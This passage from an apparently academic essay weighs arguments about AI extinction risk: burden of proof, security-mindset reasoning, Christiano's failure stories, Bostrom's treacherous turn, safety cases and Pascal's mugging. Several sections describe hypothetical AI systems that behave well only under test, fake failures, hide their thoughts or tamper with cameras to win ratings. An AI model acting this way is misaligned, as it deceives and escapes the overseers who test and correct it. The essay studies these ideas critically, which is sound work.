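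This is correct for a theory that gives us no reason to expect much evidence, but it supports pessimists less than it might seem to. The critic in that argument said that anyone who believed the right theory about the planets without evidence was merely lucky. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned* quotes other critics of Yudkowsky and Soares, who do not demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence but say that predictions are "only credible if they follow from a theory that has evidential support". These critics are right to object to confidence in an unsupported prediction, even though the prediction could still be true.

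### When both sides give numbers

Suppose one person gives AI a 33 percent chance of causing human extinction, which was Alexander's figure in 2023, and another gives it 0.1 percent. The second person says the burden of proof is on the first. If this means extinction seemed very improbable to start with, the 0.1 percent already includes that, and lowering it further because the first person has not proved their case would count the same consideration twice. If it means the first person should explain their reasons, then the second should too, because they claim to be 99.9 percent sure that AI will not cause extinction.

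It is more productive to ask why the two people's numbers differ, which they can find out without discussing the burden of proof. The odds are about 1 to 2 for one person and 1 to 999 for the other, a difference of roughly a factor of 500. All of that could come from their starting probabilities, in which case arguing about the latest evidence will not resolve their disagreement. Or they might have the same starting probability but disagree about how strongly training selects for acceptable goals, which researchers can investigate.

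Some people refuse to give a probability. *Counting arguments in AI safety* argues that nobody should assign any probability, even 50 percent, to an outcome when they know so little about the process behind it. A commenter replied by proposing a bet about a world whose fate would not affect either of them. The author would win a billion dollars if superintelligent AI did not kill everyone there and would pay one cent if it did. The commenter argued that anyone who accepts the bet must have some probability in mind. But accepting such a generous bet shows only that the author thinks the chance of survival is more than about 1 in 100 billion. The author tentatively suggested that a person might accept very favorable bets like this one and refuse any that were close to even.

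A government told that the risk is "somewhere between 5 and 60 percent" still has to decide what to allow. It could require developers to show that the risk is near the bottom of the range before they proceed, or require opponents to show that it is near the top before anyone stops development. While nobody can narrow the range, the burden of proof determines whether development continues.

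## Security reasoning and the weight of a plausible failure

Cryptographers assume a new cipher is weak until many skilled people have tried and failed to break it, without first estimating the chance that it is. Some defenders of the early arguments think people should treat powerful AI in much the same way. A plausible account of how a system could go badly wrong would then be reason enough not to trust it, even if nobody could say how likely the failure was.

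In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. He once opened a toy ant farm with a friend and found no ants, only a card to fill in with an address. The friend was surprised that ants could come by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a customer wrote down. He also described a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name. Most customers would have been pleased, but she wondered who else could get a car that way.

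Several engineers commented under the essay that they think about failure all the time. Another reader answered that engineers mostly consider failures with no intelligence behind them, such as high winds or a flood. Unlike wind, a burglar looks for the weakest part of a building.

### Passwords and assumptions

Yudkowsky took up Schneier's term in two dialogues from November 2017. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security professional called Coral explains to a philanthropist called Amber why secure software is so hard to write. Coral imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2400. If 10^100 of these make the program misbehave, a random input has a 1 in 10^2300 chance of doing so. Even at a billion random inputs a second, the program would run until the end of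 the universe without a problem. Somebody who understands the program and wants to break it may still find one of the bad inputs.

Coral then divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder one is noticing your assumptions and redesigning the system so that it no longer depends on them.

Coral's main example is a computer that keeps its users' passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid worries that an attacker will read the file, and hides it in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests also encrypting it. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so the key must be somewhere on the machine, and an attacker might steal that too. Amber could encrypt the key and hide a second key elsewhere, and so on up to seven keys. If an attacker had an independent 1 in 10 chance of finding each key,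 seven keys would reduce the danger to 1 in 10 million. But the chances are not independent, because a single bug might let the attacker read the whole disk. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of such a bug, no number of keys on that disk can reduce the danger below 1 in 100.

The better solution is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash of a password p is h(p), where h is a function that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. When a user types x, the computer calculates h(x) and checks that it matches the stored value. Somebody who steals the file gets only the hashes, and typing a hash into the login page doesn't work. The system's safety no longer depends on the file staying secret, though Coral would still protect it in case the hash function turns out to be flawed.

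Coral also recommends writing down the reasons for believing that a system is safe, using only neutral facts. "The password is too hard to guess" doesn't qualify, because "too hard" restates what the designer wants. A better version is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which for randomly chosen passwords means at least 2^50 equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker makes more than a trillion guesses. An attacker then has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of guessing any one password. The trillion-guess limit rests on further assumptions: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. These allow about 780 billion guesses.

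Writing down these assumptions makes it easier to see what they leave out. The limits apply only to guesses at the login page, but an attacker who has stolen the hashes can test guesses on another machine. At ten billion guesses a second, that machine could try all 2^50 possibilities in about 31 hours. The designer therefore needs longer passwords or a slower hash function.

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* also applies this reasoning to AI. Yudkowsky had once suggested measuring how fast an AI system was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight while nobody was watching. The person he was talking to thought such rapid improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that safety should not depend on that guess, and that the system should stop after a certain amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, whether the improvement took a year or a millisecond.

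The original argument depended on the premise that a fast takeoff would happen, which Garfinkel had good reasons to doubt. Security reasoning requires only that a fast takeoff be plausible enough that a careful designer would not count on avoiding it.

### The argument for withholding trust

Applied to AI in general, the reasoning is:

1. To call an AI system safe is to claim that it will not do catastrophic harm in any situation it meets.
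2. One credible situation in which it would do such harm defeats that claim.
3. A capable optimizer, meaning a process that searches effectively for whatever scores best by some measure, will find situations that the designers missed.
4. Nobody could repair some of the resulting failures afterwards.
5. So a plausible story of failure is reason enough to withhold trust until somebody answers it.

Parts of *Superintelligence* are more like security analysis than forecasting. In the eighth chapter, Bostrom examines methods of keeping a machine safe much as a cryptographer would examine a new cipher, by looking for ways they could fail. The most famous failure he describes is the "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well only until people can no longer stop it.

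In 2021, Paul Christiano, who had founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) to work on the theory of alignment, turned this reasoning into a research method. ARC rejects a training method if its researchers can see "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down". Christiano described his work as alternating between inventing a training method and inventing a story about how it fails.

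One of Christiano's examples is an AI that sees the world through cameras. It predicts what the cameras would show if it followed each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. The AI then chooses the plan whose video it expects people to rate most highly. But the AI may understand the world better than the raters do. Some plans would tamper with the cameras to show a wonderful future that wasn't happening, and those videos could get better ratings than any accurate one. The AI would choose such a plan without any hostility to people. Christiano thought this kind of cheating was pretty likely eventually but far from certain. The plausibility of this failure was enough reason for him to look for another method.

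His stories could fail too. In one, an AI learned to model the world at the level of atoms, in terms that people could not connect to anything they cared about. He realized the story was inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. A version with a less detailed model avoided this problem. He did this repeatedly, adding detail to a story until it failed or convinced him.

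ARC acknowledges that this approach may miss methods that work because of some feature of real machine learning systems. So when Christiano rejected a method, he was not predicting that it would fail in practice. He gave himself a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story, which suggests he did not think disaster was certain.

### Whether "safe" has to mean safe in every case

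Engineers rarely claim that something will be safe in every situation. Aviation regulators allow a passenger jet to fly even if someone can describe a way for both engines to fail, provided that each possible catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion per hour of flight.

Line 1 is therefore too strong, but the argument still works with a weaker version of it. Suppose that calling a system safe means claiming that the probability of catastrophe is below some tolerable level r. A failure story with probability p defeats that claim if p is greater than r. When the failure could kill everyone, r should be very small, so even an unlikely story may be enough. But a merely conceivable story is not enough, because somebody has to give a reason to think that p is greater than r. Christiano used a looser standard, treating a story as plausible until someone showed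 otherwise. That is fine for choosing what to work on next, but would be a poor rule for deciding what to ban.

Line 4 is the reason r should be small. Even Coral admits that companies are often right to release software with bugs and fix them as they appear, as long as the software can't destroy anything important. Without line 4, a plausible failure would usually be a reason to monitor the system.

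### Whether machine learning resembles computer security

*My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope's response to a podcast interview, attacks line 3 most directly. Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks machine learning is too unlike computer security for intuitions about one to be useful in the other. Engineers can swap neighboring layers of some neural networks with little loss of performance. They can also double a network's size without changing anything else, and it usually still works. But doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks would probably make it explode. Security is similarly delicate. Systems normally add a random string called a salt to each password before hashing it, and Pope notes that adding the salt afterwards makes it nearly useless.

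These differences are real, but they mostly show that neural networks can tolerate changes that weren't designed to do harm. Coral's one-kilobyte program also does very well on inputs like that. Image classifiers can usually cope with a little random noise, but researchers have known since 2013 that a tiny, carefully chosen change can make a classifier mistake a picture of one thing for something completely different. Pope himself points out that users who try hard enough can get a chatbot to break its rules.

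Pope's better argument is that nobody is attacking the training process. A misaligned AI would be an adversary, but it does not exist while people are still deciding how to train it. A security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that get through. A training technique that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time will not get worse in this way, so Pope considers it very close to a full solution.

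Yudkowsky had tried to answer this objection in 2017, when his character Coral told Amber that what matters is "the optimization part", not the adversary. In Christiano's camera example, for instance, nobody is trying to deceive anyone, but the search for highly rated videos still finds ones that exploit the flaw in the ratings. This reply works only when the harmful behavior scores better than the behavior people wanted. Pope advises against rewarding AIs for bad actions, though he grants that this is not easy when engineers don't know exactly what their reward system rewards. The disagreement is then about how often training rewards the wrong thing, and analogies to computer security or rocketry can't settle that.

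Pope also jokes about a parenting book that promises to ensure your children have exactly the goals you intend. The joke makes a fair point against anyone who wants complete control over an AI's values. But parents can be more relaxed, because a child who turns out badly can't usually overpower everyone else.

A 99 percent success rate is less comforting when nobody can undo a failure. If developers use a technique with that success rate on 50 powerful systems and the failures are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance of at least one failure. Pope put his own estimate of doom at around 5 percent, far above anything an aviation regulator would accept. He can think Yudkowsky is much too pessimistic and still, without contradiction, require a good reason before trusting an AI system.

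### Describing a break and demonstrating one

Security researchers who report a flaw normally supply a proof of concept, a small program that exploits it. The demonstration helps to separate serious warnings from the rest, which is useful because it is safest for an expert to warn about everything. Someone who dismisses a flaw that later causes a disaster looks foolish for years, while people soon forget a warning that came to nothing. The early AI writers only described the failures they warned about, so a security professional might reasonably have ignored their warnings.

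Defenders can answer that experts sometimes rightly stop trusting a system before anyone has a complete attack, as happened with MD5, a once widely used hash function. In 1996 the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a serious weakness in one of its components. He had not broken MD5 itself, but cryptographers began advising people to choose something else for new systems. The full break came in 2004, when Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced different inputs with the same MD5 hash. In 2008, twelve years after Dobbertin's result, another team used this break to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate secure websites.

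The example only partly supports the early writers. Other cryptographers could check Dobbertin's result, but nobody could test Bostrom's account of what a machine might do, because no such machine existed in 2014. It would be unreasonable to blame him for that, but his failure stories still deserved less weight than Dobbertin's result. By 2026 this excuse no longer held, because there were capable AI systems to test and real incidents to study.

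### Whether good behavior can count as evidence

Suppose that developers keep a new AI in a sealed test environment and it behaves perfectly in thousands of trials. According to Bostrom's treacherous turn argument, this does not show that the AI is safe, since a dangerous machine might behave well in order to get out. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher compared this argument to one in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that a good God probably does not exist, because so much suffering seems to serve no purpose. "Sceptical theists" answer that humans know too little to conclude that suffering has no purpose just because they can't see one. In Danaher's view, Bostrom similarly rejects the inference from "it seems safe" to "it is safe" by appealing to an intelligence far beyond our own.

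Bostrom allowed that a machine might deliberately fail tests to hide its abilities, and might even disguise its thoughts from anyone inspecting them. Danaher thought this led to an uncomfortable choice. If so, he asked, how do we know that Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson isn't already waiting for its chance? One response is that this suspicion is absurd, like doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow even though it always has, and that people should go back to careful testing. The other is that Bostrom is right, and that people should be far more worried than he was and perhaps stop all AI research. Danaher did not choose between these responses, but wanted both sides to settle how likely a scenario has to be before it counts.

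The comparison with the sunrise is the weakest part of his case, because the sun does not rise in order to win our trust. Some machines have behaved well only during tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, some of these cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. People did not give up on induction as a result. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test.

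A passed test is less reassuring the more often a dangerous system would also pass. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a system is dangerous, and that a safe one always passes. A pass lowers that chance to about 2.4 percent if a dangerous system would pass 10 percent of the time, but only to 19.8 percent if it would pass 99 percent of the time. There were other reasons to think that Watson could not plan a deception, so its good behavior was informative. Good behavior is much less informative when a system understands the test and has something to gain by passing.

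The second of Yudkowsky's dialogues, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, makes a similar point about ordinary software. A businessman called Mr. Topaz wants to build drones that buy and sell goods, and he is satisfied once tests show that they don't crash or give away too much money. Those tests can find faults that turn up in normal use, but they are poor at finding faults that appear only when somebody is looking for a way to rob the drones.

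Danaher's objection is much stronger against someone who discounts every test in advance. If they assume a machine can fake its behavior, its failures and even its private thoughts, nothing developers observe could show that it is trustworthy, and their demand for evidence is not sincere. Defenders of the treacherous turn need to say which observations would reassure them. They might accept tests that a system can't distinguish from normal use, or evidence that it can't deceive anyone.

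### Distrust and prediction

Schneier's student found a way to steal cars from a dealership, but she had no evidence that anyone had done it. Schneier thought it was debatable whether the dealership should change its procedure. The student's discovery shows that the procedure is insecure, but to predict a theft, we would need to know how many thieves are in the area and whether any have noticed the flaw.

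The argument for withholding trust has the same limit. If lines 2 to 4 hold, people should not trust a powerful AI until somebody has answered the plausible stories of failure. But this doesn't support the claim that the system people build will probably have a harmful goal, which is line 5 of the original case for catastrophe. A person can refuse to trust a system that has a 95 percent chance of being harmless, just as they would refuse to board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing.

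Yudkowsky does not always respect this limit. In the second dialogue, Coral calls a difficult project without a security expert among its leaders "totally, irretrievably doomed", and puts the odds against Mr. Topaz's drones at a million to one. MIRI cites the state of the internet as support. Pessimism is reasonable for software that handles money and that thousands of thieves can attack, but nobody had a comparable record for superintelligent machines.

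Some of Christiano's readers argued about the same step. One wrote that most possible bridges would fall down at once, yet a person could keep winning money by betting that real bridges will stay up. Another replied that such bets depend on somebody knowing how to design a bridge that stays up, and that nobody could yet do the equivalent for AI. That is a good reason not to drive across an untested bridge, but it would support a prediction of collapse only if people were going to open the bridge before anyone had learned how to build one that stays up.

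### Asking developers for a safety case

If the right response to a plausible failure is to withhold trust, developers need a way to earn it. Developers in other dangerous industries write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases from the operators of offshore installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988.

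*Security Mindset*, a short explanation of the idea, says that arguments of this kind should rest on as few assumptions as possible, each very certain, and end in a meaningful guarantee. This is partly because an argument that needs ten independent assumptions, each 95 percent likely to be true, has only about a 60 percent chance of having no false ones. *Security Mindset* also notes that people who are good at finding holes are not necessarily good at building such arguments, which may help explain why the early literature contains so many more failures than solutions.

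Yudkowsky tried to sketch a security argument for AI at the end of the first dialogue. Instead of "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone", a developer would write that a particular training process can reach only networks with certain properties, and that no network with those properties would work out how to kill its programmers. He admitted that this version still relied too much on wording about what the developer wants. In 2017, nobody could have specified those properties.

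By 2025 the idea had moved from essays into company policies and public campaigns. That September, Google DeepMind said it reviewed a safety case before publicly releasing any model that reached certain thresholds of dangerous capability, and it extended the practice to some large-scale internal uses. In October, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. The ban would cover a whole class of systems until scientists outside the companies were satisfied, whereas DeepMind judged its own safety cases one model at a time.

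A month later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares had filled their book with vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. This is a serious criticism of a book that predicts human extinction, but it is a weaker reply to someone who asks developers for a safety case, because flaws in a critic's argument don't show that a system is safe.

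But the word "unfalsifiable" does create a problem for people who want safety cases. As Danaher argued, a developer can't meet a standard that no evidence would satisfy. Christiano's standard was at least possible to meet. He hoped for convincing arguments rather than a proof of safety, followed by several years in which people tried to think of a plausible failure and couldn't, and then a lot of experimental work. Ciphers earn trust in roughly this way. But cryptographers can usually keep using an old cipher while they examine a new one, whereas an AI company with competitors may not want to wait that long.

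## Acting on a risk that has not been proved

An AI company that waits for a convincing safety case gives up revenue, and its customers go without a product that might have helped them. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a precaution is worth these losses, usually long before anyone can prove that the danger is real.

People who act on a risk don't have to believe that a disaster is likely. Most people who buy fire insurance don't expect a fire. Philosophy Now's *Pascal’s Artificial Intelligence Wager* asks how probable the destruction of humanity would have to be to outweigh the benefits of the activity that might cause it. There is no single answer, because the probability that would justify a few research grants is much lower than the one that would justify shutting down an industry.

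### When a precaution pays

Let p be the probability of disaster, r the share of that risk that a precaution would remove, L the loss if the disaster happened, and C the cost of the precaution. On average the precaution prevents a loss of p × r × L, so it pays when

p × r × L > C

Suppose that L = 100, r = 0.2 and C = 1. The expected saving is 20p, which exceeds C when p is above 5 percent. Someone who is 90 percent sure that nothing will go wrong should still take this precaution.

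The threshold moves a great deal with the size of the precaution. The costs and shares below are invented, and L is 100 throughout.

| Precaution | C | r | Pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small research program | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Compulsory tests before release | 1 | 0.2 | 5% |
| A six-month pause | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10% |
| A halt lasting decades | 20 | 0.5 | 40% |

With these figures, someone who shared Garfinkel's 2020 estimate of 0.1 to 1 percent would pay for the research and reject everything else. He took roughly that position, and it is consistent.

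Most of the dispute over the early arguments is about p, but r matters just as much. If a halt stopped careful developers while careless ones carried on, r could be negative, and then no value of p would justify the halt. Research can also show whether a more burdensome precaution is necessary, a benefit the formula leaves out.

The threshold also falls as L rises. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposed his title as a slogan for this principle because he thought even scientists kept forgetting it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that freezing weather made a launch too dangerous. Their managers agreed at first, but overruled them after NASA officials objected. The seals failed and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed to keep catastrophic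 failures to no more than 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the true figure was about 1 in 100.

Price criticized a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. He argued that dismissing a real danger would do far more harm than investigating one that turned out not to exist, so dismissing the AI risk requires an exceptionally strong case. He suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk.

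Price is right about dismissing the danger, but "taking a risk seriously" could mean anything from commissioning a study to stopping all development. The *Challenger* engineers did not need to prove that the seals would fail, because waiting for warmer weather would have removed most of the extra risk and had few drawbacks. Someone who wants to stop AI research for decades needs a better argument than the engineers did.

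### A calculated risk is no safer than the calculation

Scientists sometimes calculate that the risk of a catastrophe is too small to justify any precaution. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Bostrom's colleagues Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, explains why other people should not simply adopt the calculated risk as their own estimate. Its test case is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth.

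Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the scientists' argument is sound. The scientists have calculated P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if they have made no serious mistake. But the public needs to know P(X):

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The total is therefore about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. In their example, Ord and colleagues used one in a thousand for both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one,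 which gives a total of about one in a million.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. The mistake may be in the calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. It may be in the model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test overlooked the contribution of one kind of lithium, and the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Or it may be in the background theory. Before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating the Earth, Lord Kelvin calculated that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old.

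Particle physicists had also made a mistake. An influential 1999 analysis of an earlier American accelerator put one of the risks below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there would be about a 0.3 percent chance of at least one. In 2005, after the accelerator had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. Physicists had been reassured that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. But nobody would be left to notice if they had, so any observers would find their planet intact even if such disasters were common. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The risk was tiny despite the flaw, which is a reason not to assume that P(X|not A) is large.

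*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who defended the LHC, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. If his argument had a one in a million chance of being flawed, the overall risk could be that low only if the risk given a flawed argument were below 10^-34. Nobody can justify that much confidence. The safety analysis he published with Steven Giddings was more careful, giving no number and relying on a series of arguments, each of which still applied if the previous one failed. Ord and colleagues thought this was a good way to reduce the chance of a hidden mistake but still considered the analysis insufficient on its own.

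Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their formula also reduces very high estimates of danger. The asymmetry between claims of safety and claims of danger comes from combining the formula with a low threshold for action.

The research program in the table is worthwhile when p is above 0.1 percent. Suppose an argument for danger has only a 1 in 50 chance of being sound, but would imply a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if it were. Then p is at least 1 percent, which is ten times the threshold. If someone opposes even the research because of an argument that would reduce the risk to zero if sound, and the risk would otherwise be 10 percent, they need to be more than 99 percent sure that their argument is sound.

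The first argument falls far short of the 40 percent threshold for the decades-long halt. The second person hardly needs an argument, because 10 percent is already too low to justify a halt. Pessimists therefore have the easier task only when they ask for measures that require little sacrifice.

### Possibilities on both sides

The weak point in Ord and colleagues' method is P(X|not A), because an alarmed person can set it to almost any number. Some people objected that the method would prohibit dropping a pencil, since nobody can rule out that it would lead to disaster. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world as dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out.

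Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, worked out a more general answer for debates about nanotechnology. He addressed "mere possibility arguments", which go from "A can lead to B" and "B would be bad" to "we should not do A". An optimist can argue in the same way that we should do A because it can lead to something good. Hansson warned that people can produce an unlimited number of these arguments and tend to notice the ones that support what they already think.

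Some mere possibility arguments are good ones. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. He should listen to a warning that it might be loaded, even though there is no reason to think it is. The threshold for acting is low because he loses nothing by putting the pistol down. A mere possibility of harm is a much weaker reason for scientists to stop developing tiny devices that carry drugs around the body. The devices might prove toxic years later, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

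Hansson proposed two tests for arguments that A could lead to B. An argument fails the test of alternative effects if A could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. It fails the test of alternative causes if B is just as plausible without A. For example, some people feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. This argument fails the second test because most useful technologies might do the same, including whatever would be funded instead.

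The early AI arguments pass the second test fairly easily, because instrumental convergence is a reason to worry specifically about capable machines with goals, not about new technology in general. The first test is harder, because a superintelligent machine might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war that would otherwise have killed everyone. Defenders can answer that their account of how the machine would cause harm is more detailed than the optimists' account of how it would prevent harm. That may be true, but they are then claiming that the harm is more plausible than the benefit, and they need evidence for that claim.

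Hansson later added, in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011), that people should judge how serious a possibility is partly by how new it is and whether its effects would be limited in space or time. Superintelligence scores highly for both novelty and lack of limits, which makes it a good candidate for investigation, but these properties do not make it more probable.

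### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* repeats the familiar objection that many religions promise eternal rewards for different beliefs.

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) invented a version with finite stakes. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3^^^^3 is far larger. The threat is absurd, but L is so large that p × r × L exceeds five dollars at almost any probability a person would think to assign. Giving lower probabilities to more complicated claims doesn't solve the problem, because the number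 of victims can grow much faster than the length of the threat's description.

Yudkowsky presented the case as an unsolved puzzle and said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money. The case shows that the threshold formula is unreliable when p is too small to estimate and L has no limit. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives two practical reasons for this. People are very bad at reasoning about probabilities like one in a sextillion, and anyone who takes one such possibility seriously has to consider countless others.

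Critics have often accused people who worry about AI of falling for Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky replied to one of them that "PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS". He said he would disown any argument for supporting MIRI that put the chance that work on friendly AI would save the world at 1 in 2,000 or less, because he did not take on long-term projects with odds that poor. In the discussion of the post *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse*, he wrote that he was usually happy to ignore a one-time probability of 0.1 percent, but that 10 percent was much too high to ignore in a major decision. A commenter there quoted his statement that he would "abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk.

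Yudkowsky and the first critic discussed a recorded talk in which the speaker multiplied four estimates. The speaker gave an 80 percent chance that people would eventually build advanced AI, an 80 percent chance that it would kill everyone without safeguards, a 40 percent chance that people would develop safeguards, and a 30 percent chance that current work would be the reason they did. The product is a little over 7 percent. Yudkowsky did not endorse every figure, but he pointed out that people start internet companies with a 7 percent chance of a large payoff.

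The critic objected to the last figure. A donor would have to believe there was a 30 percent chance that everyone would live if this organization received funding and die if it didn't. This is a strong objection. Replacing the 30 percent with 0.1 percent lowers the product to about 1 in 4,000, below Yudkowsky's own limit.

Yudkowsky's partial answer was that a large effort with a good chance of success is not a Pascal's wager just because each extra dollar makes only a tiny difference. *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia entry for effective altruists, uses voting to make the same point. One vote hardly ever decides an election, but voters can still have a good reason to turn out. This answer depends on the whole effort having a reasonable chance of success, so it is not enough to show that the risk is high.

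Other defenders agree that the case for acting should not rest on the large payoff alone. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* explains that a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 risk is ordinary, and warns against treating the future as so vast that probabilities hardly matter. But some writers came close to doing that. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes Bostrom's calculation that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad argues that such estimates inflate the value of reducing the risk. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews reported hearing people at an effective altruism conference defend work on AI risk even if its chance of success was arbitrarily small.

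So the reply that defenders never relied on tiny probabilities is accurate about Yudkowsky's stated position, but not about everyone who used these arguments. Defenders don't always notice that this reply commits them to showing that the probability of catastrophe is not tiny, and the rigor critique applies to that part of their case. Price says that the Pascal's mugging objection is irrelevant because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". But some of the people who claim them rely on the same informal arguments, so their numbers are not independent support. Defenders still have less to prove than if they had to show that a catastrophe is probable, since a 1 percent chance is enough to justify many precautions.

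### The precautionary principle and the cost of delay

People who favor caution often appeal to the precautionary principle. In the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This fits the threshold formula well, because a measure is cost-effective only if it does enough good to justify its cost. In stronger versions, nobody may start a potentially dangerous activity until they have shown it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that such versions would forbid everything, including precautions, because precautions can be dangerous too.

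The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield illustrates his point. Its manufacturer withdrew it in the United States in 1999 because it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants. Few American children died of rotavirus, so the withdrawal was a reasonable precaution there. But rotavirus was killing more than 400,000 children a year, mostly in poor countries, and the next vaccines did not arrive until 2006.

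Delaying AI could do harm in the same way. The software manager who demanded "actual proof" of the danger also argued that advanced AI would cure diseases, so anyone who slowed it down would be responsible for the deaths in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 6 million deaths, while extinction would kill 8 billion. If we count only people alive today, the delay saves lives on average when p × r is greater than 6 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.075 percent.

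If the extra year removes a tenth of the risk, the delay is worthwhile when p is above 0.75 percent. If it removes a hundredth, p has to be above 7.5 percent, and if it removes a thousandth, above 75 percent. Someone who asks for a delay should therefore explain what people would do with the time.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because he counted all the people who might live in the future. The manager had read this argument and replied that he gave potential lives no value. They could therefore disagree about whether to wait even if they had no dispute about the facts.

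### How much rigor each precaution needs

A small research program needs the least justification. Someone has to describe a specific way a disaster could happen, show that it passes Hansson's tests, and answer the obvious objections well enough that a probability of a few tenths of a percent is reasonable. Bostrom and Omohundro had done this by 2014. They could leave line 5 of the original argument unproved because research is worth funding even if developers will probably avoid harmful goals.

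The case for compulsory tests requires evidence about the tests as well as the danger. In the table, the tests remove a fifth of the risk. If a deceptive machine could pass nearly every test, as Bostrom feared, the tests might remove only a hundredth, and p would have to be above 100 percent for them to be worthwhile. An informal story about deception can therefore weaken the case for the tests it seems to support, unless somebody shows that they would catch deceptive machines or reveal something else developers could fix.

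The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Such a pause would require a larger sacrifice than research, but it would be easy to reverse. The letter's supporters did not need to prove that a disaster was coming, but they needed a believable plan for making AI safer within six months and reasons to expect other developers to stop too.

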